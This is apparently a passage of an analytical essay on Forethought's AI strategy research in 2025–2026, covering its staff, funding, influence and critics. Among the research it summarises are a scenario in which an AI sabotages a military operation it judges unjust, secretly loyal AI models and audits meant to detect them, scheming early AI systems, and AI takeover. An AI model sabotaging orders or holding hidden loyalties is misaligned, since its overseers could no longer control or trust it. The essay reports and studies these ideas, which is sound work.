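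The example also depends on F being low. MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that on most plausible moral views only a narrow range of futures would be close to the best, and that even common-sense utopias would miss most of the available value. They did not expect society to find those futures by default, though trade and compromise between people with different values would help. A reader who thinks a free and prosperous world would already achieve most of the available value should give F a much higher value, which shrinks the gap between the two kinds of work. Another objection is that the effects of efforts to improve F will fade over long periods. MacAskill answered that some events in the near future could have lasting and predictable effects, which fits his concern about AI helping regimes to entrench themselves.

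### AI character and the work of 2026

In 2026 the group focused more on particular institutions and decisions. William MacAskill's page on Forethought lists a January series on how countries might build AGI together, and in February MacAskill told Wiblin that a coalition of democracies would be safer than any single actor. By March he had turned to the behaviour of AI systems.

MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, defined character as the stable dispositions that guide an AI system in ethically important situations, including how honest, obedient or cooperative it is. They compared future AI systems to people whose choices had changed history, such as the Soviet special forces commanders who refused to storm the Russian parliament building in 1991. If AI systems run armies and ministries, the companies that train them will in effect choose who runs those institutions.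 An AI system ordered to make a new regiment loyal to one general might comply, or it might refuse and report him.

MacAskill and Davidson thought the best argument against their view was that companies would have little choice about how their AI systems behave. Customers, governments and competitors would push companies towards whatever behaviour sold well or helped win wars, and users could often override dispositions they disliked. MacAskill and Davidson replied that these pressures leave room for variation, especially if only a few companies lead. They added that constitutional crises are too rare for the market to shape how an AI system behaves in one, and that early products may shape what the public expects from later ones. The point about rare crises is the most convincing, because a company could make an AI system less willing to help with a coup without losing many customers.

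They proposed that a broad coalition of powerful groups agree in advance on what AI systems will and will not do, which they called "compromise alignment". They did not say that AI should always follow its own ethical judgement. In one of their scenarios, an AI system sabotages a military operation that it reasonably thinks is unjust, and the government replaces it with one that simply obeys.

Forethought's researchers also published *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* (2026), a list of organisations and tools that other people could create. The top item was an independent body to test AI systems' character and hold companies to their own published rules. The second was a set of tests and data for automating macrostrategy, which is research on the largest strategic questions about humanity's future. Forethought was already working on character evaluation and space governance.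 The list partly addresses a weakness in MacAskill's early case, which offered little on what good work in the area would look like.

### If extinction is the default

The most serious challenge to Forethought's priorities comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California. They argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they called for an international halt to its development. If they are right, plans for sharing resources in space or giving rights to AI systems will almost certainly never matter.

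In MacAskill's own S × F model, the benefit of raising the chance of survival depends heavily on how high that chance already is. Raising it from 80% to 85% increases the expected value of the future by about 6%, while raising it from 5% to 10% doubles that value. Someone who thinks the chance is 5% has a strong reason to work on survival first, even if surviving futures would be far from ideal.

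MacAskill's reply is partly a disagreement about the odds of AI takeover. He and Moorhouse called the risk substantial and said it deserved much more attention, but did not treat it as close to certain. They cited a survey in which just over half of AI researchers put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment through loss of control at 10% or more. If the chance is nearer 10% than 95%, the other challenges will matter in most futures. They also thought human power grabs might come first, because AI systems can seize power more easily with help from willing people who already have some.

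He also argued that the two kinds of work overlap. MacAskill and Davidson suggested that some dispositions might be easier to train into AI than others, and that a misaligned but risk-averse AI might cooperate instead of risking a takeover attempt. Good values might partly survive even in a system that did take over. Yudkowsky and Soares, and others who share their view of current methods, would doubt that training can reliably give a superintelligent system any such disposition.

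The disagreement is sharpest over speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse wanted to slow the fastest part of an intelligence explosion, but one method they suggested was to start the explosion earlier, so that fewer easy gains would be left to make all at once. Anyone who thinks the first superintelligent system will probably be fatal would consider an earlier start reckless, even if it slowed the fastest part.

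### The launch forecast in late 2026

Forethought's founders thought AI was most likely to take over most AI research between roughly 2027 and 2033. It was too early to score this forecast in December 2026, though work done after it was made had some bearing on it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse had suggested setting the official start of an intelligence explosion at the point when AI automates half of machine-learning researchers' labour. High test scores do not show that this point is close. The best models of early 2025 matched experts on machine-learning problems with time limits of up to about four hours, but researchers also have to choose between research directions, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for experiments to finish.

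In Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter in November 2026, James Tillman gave a further reason to expect fast progress. He wrote that some models now keep doing better on a task as they are given more computing power, even far more than they used on almost any task in training. A company could therefore use enormous computing power on one important problem, such as finding a more efficient algorithm, without training on many problems of that size. He thought AI companies had begun to master this only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields, and that it probably worked best where partial progress was easy to recognise.

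Other forecasters disagreed widely about timing. In April 2025, a month after Forethought's launch, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, the earliest year in the range Forethought's founders gave. The same month, the researcher Ege Erdil told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected full automation to be decades away. Erdil had co-written the estimates of returns to software research that MacAskill and Moorhouse cited, so people can accept similar evidence about r and still expect a much slower transition.

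In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expected AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argued that people and institutions would set the speed at which AI changed the world. MacAskill and Moorhouse also thought institutions would be slow, but they saw this as the danger, because technology would advance faster than the people meant to govern it could respond. Kapoor and his co-authors have the better case where hospitals, courts or millions of workers must adopt a technology for it to have an effect. Their argument is less reassuring about coups, because a small group controlling a powerful system would not have to wait for everyone else to adopt it.

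## Staff, money, influence and reception, 2025 to December 2026

Forethought had nine staff in October 2025, seven months after its launch, and six of them were researchers. By November 2026 its *About us* page listed fourteen people, nine of them researchers. All four founders were still there. Dalton was the director, Sidhu-Brar ran operations, and MacAskill and Davidson were senior research fellows.

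The other three had jobs outside research. Lexi Scholefield was chief of staff. Stefan Torges, the head of strategic initiatives, looks for people who can act on the group's research and helps them do it. On its *Donate* page, Forethought lists his current work on AI-enabled coups, which includes policy proposals, plans for auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, and efforts to get security teams to guard those systems against tampering. At the launch, the founders expected to reach specialists mainly by publishing.

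Jessica McCurdy's title is "Head of Foundry", which Forethought does not explain on its staff page. Foundry may be a unit that helps start new organisations. This is a guess based on the name and on a list of projects for other people to create, which Forethought published in 2026.

At least one researcher has left. In November 2026 Forethought introduced Avi Parrack, who had worked on AI and space, as a former member of the team. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote the launch paper with MacAskill, and Lizka Vaintrob, another early researcher, are not on the staff list. They may have left or moved to another role, such as fellow or affiliate. MacAskill has said that outsiders probably do not realise how involved some affiliates and collaborators are, especially Toby Ord, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Lukas Finnveden.

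### Who pays for it

Forethought launched with two unnamed donors and enough money to last until about March 2026. By late 2025 it had raised $5.2 million in twelve months from private donors and institutions, according to *Research on how to navigate the transition*, its appeal on the funding site Manifund.

Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) set out two possible budgets for 2026, one of $4.1 million for about 13 full-time posts and one of $5.1 million for about 16. Forethought could already afford the smaller budget until mid-December 2026. It wanted $2.4 million to continue at that size until June 2027, or $3.9 million to expand. The extra $1.5 million would cover the $1 million difference between the budgets in 2026 and about $0.5 million in the first half of 2027.

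Each budget comes to about $320,000 per post, including programmes and overheads. At late-2025 exchange rates, $320,000 would have paid for nearly 50 of the old foundation's £5,000 stipends. It is unclear how much of the $3.9 million Forethought later raised. It had fourteen staff in November 2026, a number between those in the two plans, although some may have been part-time.

Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025, had funded the old foundation directly. Both it and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, evaluated the new group and recommended it to other donors. A reader asked Dalton why Coefficient had not filled the funding gap with money from Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of its funds. Dalton replied that Good Ventures had recently confirmed that Forethought did not fit its preferences, and that he could not comment on its reasons.

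Forethought therefore depends mostly on private donors, and it does not name them on its staff or fundraising pages. Without the names, readers cannot tell whether its largest donors own shares in AI companies, which matters because Forethought advises those companies and proposes rules for them. Some donors do have ordinary reasons for wanting privacy.

### What the work has influenced

In late 2025 Forethought reported more than 20 papers and over 100,000 views of its research. It also listed several effects on other organisations, though most of the evidence for these comes from Forethought itself.

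The charity 80,000 Hours placed extreme power concentration second in its revised ranking of the world's most pressing problems. Forethought reports that 80,000 Hours called Forethought's research one of the main influences on the new ranking. This is plausible, because the subject is close to Davidson's work on coups and 80,000 Hours had interviewed both him and MacAskill at length. But 80,000 Hours is also a close ally of Forethought, since MacAskill co-founded it.

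Influence over AI companies would matter more. Forethought had advised some of them on their model specs, the documents that set out how their AI systems should behave. It did not name the companies or identify any rule that changed as a result, so any effect on their published rules cannot be traced. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), MacAskill said that even at the leading companies only a few people worked on AI character. If so, a few conversations could make a difference without leaving any public record.

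Two comments on the Manifund appeal suggest that people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind read Forethought's work. Ethan Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that Forethought had been among the biggest influences on his research and had raised areas he had not considered. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote that important people at both companies thought highly of the group. These comments are good evidence that Forethought has affected what safety researchers study, but neither describes a change in how a company trains or restricts its models.

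In the opening summary of its *Donate* page, Forethought says its research "helped to catalyze" the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, a venture capital fund founded by Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up programme Y Combinator. Further down the page, it says the research "led to the creation" of the fund. Without Ralston's own account, "helped to catalyze" is the safer description because it claims less.

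Forethought's researchers also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment of advanced AI with more than 100 authors. The organisers evidently valued their expertise, but with so many contributors it is hard to tell how much Forethought shaped the conclusions. Forethought says its paper on AI tools for reducing existential risk informed a call for fellows by another non-profit, the Future of Life Foundation.

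### Praise, and a question without an answer

Many of Forethought's strongest supporters are close to it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, called it a successor to the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team, the two groups its founders had taken as models. Joe Carlsmith, who moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, thought it was the world's best institution for macrostrategy. MacAskill had thanked him for help with an essay, and Forethought's staff say most of the team share an outlook much like Carlsmith's. Zach Freitas-Groff praised Forethought's team and its influence on AI companies, but he works for Longview, which was recommending Forethought to donors.

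These ties make the testimonials weak evidence of how an informed outsider would see the work, though they do not make the praise insincere. Few people know this field well enough to judge the work, and most of them know each other.

Forethought's *Donate* page quotes one sentence from Nanda, in which he says the group does great work and that he is happy to support it, and notes that the sentence comes from a longer comment. The full comment, on the Manifund appeal, was more qualified. Nanda wrote that he had not engaged much with the research himself and was relying on the opinions of people he respected and on the strong record of this kind of work. He had invited Forethought to apply for a grant from money he controlled, but thought his contribution was not critical and would mainly make faster growth more comfortable.

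Around October 2026 another commenter on the appeal, Serhat, asked for a better measure of success than publications, podcast views and influence among like-minded researchers. Serhat thought the estimates behind the software intelligence explosion paper were too wide to settle whether progress would accelerate. The coups paper identified plausible threats, but Serhat saw no evidence of how likely each was and no way to test whether the safeguards would reduce them. Serhat also asked what independently verifiable outcome would show that the research was working, and what finding would convince Forethought that a major part of its agenda was wrong. Forethought had posted no reply by December 2026.

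Researchers could train a model with a secret loyalty, give it to auditors without telling them what the loyalty is, and measure how often the auditors find it. Forethought already planned to support technical work on detecting such loyalties, so it could set a target for the audits and report the results. No similar test exists for its claims about the value of the distant future or the best way to divide resources in space.

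In the appeal, Forethought listed its most likely causes of failure: choosing the wrong questions, not getting anyone to act on good ideas, losing talented staff, and being too slow if AGI came extremely soon. The list is frank, but it does not include any result that would lead the group to drop a line of research.

### Criticism from the staff

Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside the group. In October 2025 Vaintrob wrote a public post, intended to help with recruitment, about the reasons for and against working there. She thought that the team's range of worldviews was too narrow, that much of its work built on one cluster of ideas about AI, and that researchers did not always notice when the assumptions they borrowed conflicted. For example, proposals to make deals with early AI systems that might be scheming against people seemed to her to assume a good deal about what kind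 of entities those systems would be.

Vaintrob also thought her colleagues were too quick to look for solvable problems before trying to understand a confusing situation. They tended to think more in terms of welfare and utility than of rights, virtues or relationships. The team did not run formal experiments and had more experience in analytic philosophy and economic modelling than in machine learning, policy or history.

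A research fellow who had been at Forethought for six weeks liked the independence and their colleagues' kindness but worried that the group was something of an echo chamber. The fellow had previously done empirical research and missed getting quick feedback from reality. To them, people at Forethought could seem to be just writing documents, with no clear prospect of making progress.

Dalton agreed with most of Vaintrob's criticisms and hoped that new hires would bring other perspectives. He disagreed that the staff worked poorly together, since they wrote most of their papers jointly. He also disagreed that they gave each other too little feedback, since managers and researchers exchanged detailed comments every week, but he wanted to add a broader monthly review. He pointed to Torges's appointment as a way to make research lead to action, but admitted that the group was still working out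 how to do this.

Another colleague accepted that most of the team had similar views on AI but thought they had mostly reached them independently. This is a partial defence at best, because people who reason their way to the same view from the same background can share a mistake just as easily as people who copy one another. MacAskill replied that the team disagreed about many things, including the risk of AI takeover, whether to pause AI development, and whether the *Better Futures* essays were right at all.

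One reply to Vaintrob was that she supplied some of the diversity she was asking for. If she has since left, the group has lost some of that diversity. The research staff still grew from six to nine, but names and job titles cannot show whether the new researchers disagree with the old ones about anything important.

### MacAskill's plan for effective altruism

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (October 2025), MacAskill asked the wider movement to take up Forethought's agenda. He had written the essay as a memo for a meeting of the movement's leaders. He wrote that some people thought effective altruism had done its job by drawing attention to AI and could now fade away, while others wanted it to return to global poverty, animal welfare and effective giving. MacAskill wanted it to keep those causes and also take on the mission of making the transition to a post-AGI society go well.

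He suggested that roughly 30% or more of the material in introductory courses should cover causes other than AI safety, biological risks, animal welfare and global health, and that about half of the online debate should be about the AGI transition. He also suggested that around 15% of people in the movement should work mainly on the newer causes, rising to 30% or more later. His examples of these causes included AI welfare, AI character, AI-driven persuasion, coups and space governance.

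MacAskill's main argument was that very few people worked in these areas. Alignment researchers had training fellowships, and some employers offered them starting pay of around $1 million a year, including shares. The newer areas had almost nothing comparable. He acknowledged that this also made the newer areas hard to enter, and expected most people to follow other careers for the time being and switch when there were more places to work.

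University groups were a special case. If a typical member is 20 and needs three years to become useful, they would start contributing in 2028 at the earliest, which may be too late to help much with alignment. The old foundation's doctoral fellowships had an even longer delay. MacAskill thought many of the newer areas would still matter by then, and would matter more if AI progress turned out to be slow. His argument works better for AI welfare than for coups or space law, which he and Moorhouse had considered urgent.

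MacAskill also responded to people who said he had left effective altruism for AI. "I haven't switched my focus away from EA at all," he wrote, explaining that following the movement's principles meant working on whatever mattered most as the world changed. This fits how he had always defined effective altruism, but his critics are right that his daily work and most of his research topics have changed.

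He described his current focus as a plan for the next five years, after which he would reassess, so the review should come around 2030. He thought there was a reasonable chance that better-than-human AI would not arrive within ten years, even after investment in it had grown as far as it could. In that case progress would slow and the wait might be much longer.

### What readers objected to

Nick Laing, a reader who agreed with much of the essay, thought it undervalued people who were already doing good on a large scale. He argued that the movement could succeed without a constant supply of new ideas, and that people with years of experience in one cause should not abandon it too quickly. MacAskill replied that he wanted new ideas only because the movement would do much less good than it could if it chose the wrong priorities.

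The researcher Wei Dai worried, more fundamentally, that questions such as whether AI systems are conscious might take decades to answer, and that resolving them in time could therefore require a long pause in AI development. He thought a movement whose members had built careers on their own solutions might then resist the pause. MacAskill favoured slowing AI at around human level, but thought the first months of delay would bring the largest gains. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of an intelligence explosion's length, stretching the explosion from six months to a year is worth as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and is far easier to achieve.

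Dai answered that the gains from a pause look different when success requires solving several problems. In one of Dai's examples, the chance of solving a single problem after a pause of length x is 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10). If x is in years, the chance starts at 50% and rises by 25 percentage points in the first decade but only 12.5 in the second. The chance of solving four such problems starts at about 6% and rises by 25 points in the first decade and 27 in the second. This is a good reply if failing at any one problem would ruin the future. If solving three out of four would still achieve most of the value, MacAskill's case for a short delay is stronger.

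Other readers doubted that a movement with so many utilitarians was suited to the work. One, who was already working on several of the newer topics, would not want the number of people working on them to double if all the newcomers leaned towards consequentialism, because they might miss problems with culture, institutions or what counts as a single AI's identity. Vaintrob had a similar concern about Forethought. MacAskill agreed that effective altruists should not be the only people involved, but almost nobody else was doing the work.

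MacAskill had conceded that his case might look weak to someone who thought an AI takeover was very likely. Ord, also a Forethought affiliate, thought MacAskill had conceded too much. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a takeover and, if people avoid one, a 90% chance that they waste most of the future's potential. The chance of a very good future is then 1%. Eliminating either risk raises it to 10%, but halving both raises it to about 30%. This result depends on the second risk being large and reducible, which is the part of Forethought's case with the least evidence.

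### Outside critics

Most criticism from outside the movement has been about longtermism or effective altruism in general, and it involves Forethought mainly through MacAskill. One exception is *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated systems. It quotes MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate that AI's research effort is growing more than twentyfold a year as an example of technological determinism, the belief that a technology will arrive whatever people decide. The charge is only partly fair, because although MacAskill and Moorhouse extrapolated from recent trends, they also proposed ways to slow the fastest part of an intelligence explosion, and MacAskill has said that AGI may not arrive within a decade.

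In *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2026) objected to how MacAskill and Ord presented longtermism. She wrote that they claimed to be breaking from standard effective altruism but did not say that the views that inspired longtermism had circulated in Silicon Valley decades earlier. She described longtermism as a view that prioritizes removing threats to a vast future in space. That description fits much of the earlier longtermist work better than it fits *Better Futures*, which looks beyond survival.

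In late 2026 the debate shifted to money. KQED reported in *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* that Anthropic had pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders had promised to give away 80% of theirs. Before the company's stock-market listing, Émile Torres (2026) warned in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that billions of dollars would flow to effective altruism, a movement Torres considers a dangerous cult. Torres also brought up MacAskill's early role as a moral adviser to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. In November, Connor Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI.

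On 29 November the *Sunday Times* published an interview in which MacAskill welcomed the prospect of "a huge unlock of charitable money" over the following year. The blogger nescio13 (2026), who opposes longtermism but not effective altruism, called the interview celebratory in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future*. The interviewer did not ask whether effective altruists had helped create the danger they now wanted to fund work against.

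It is not known whether Forethought will receive any of this money. Nanda had already mentioned possible gifts from Anthropic employees when he explained his grant in 2025, and Forethought is an obvious candidate because it relies on private donors sympathetic to its ideas. Accepting such gifts would link it financially to a company whose conduct it studies. It could at least publish the names of its large donors and how much they gave.
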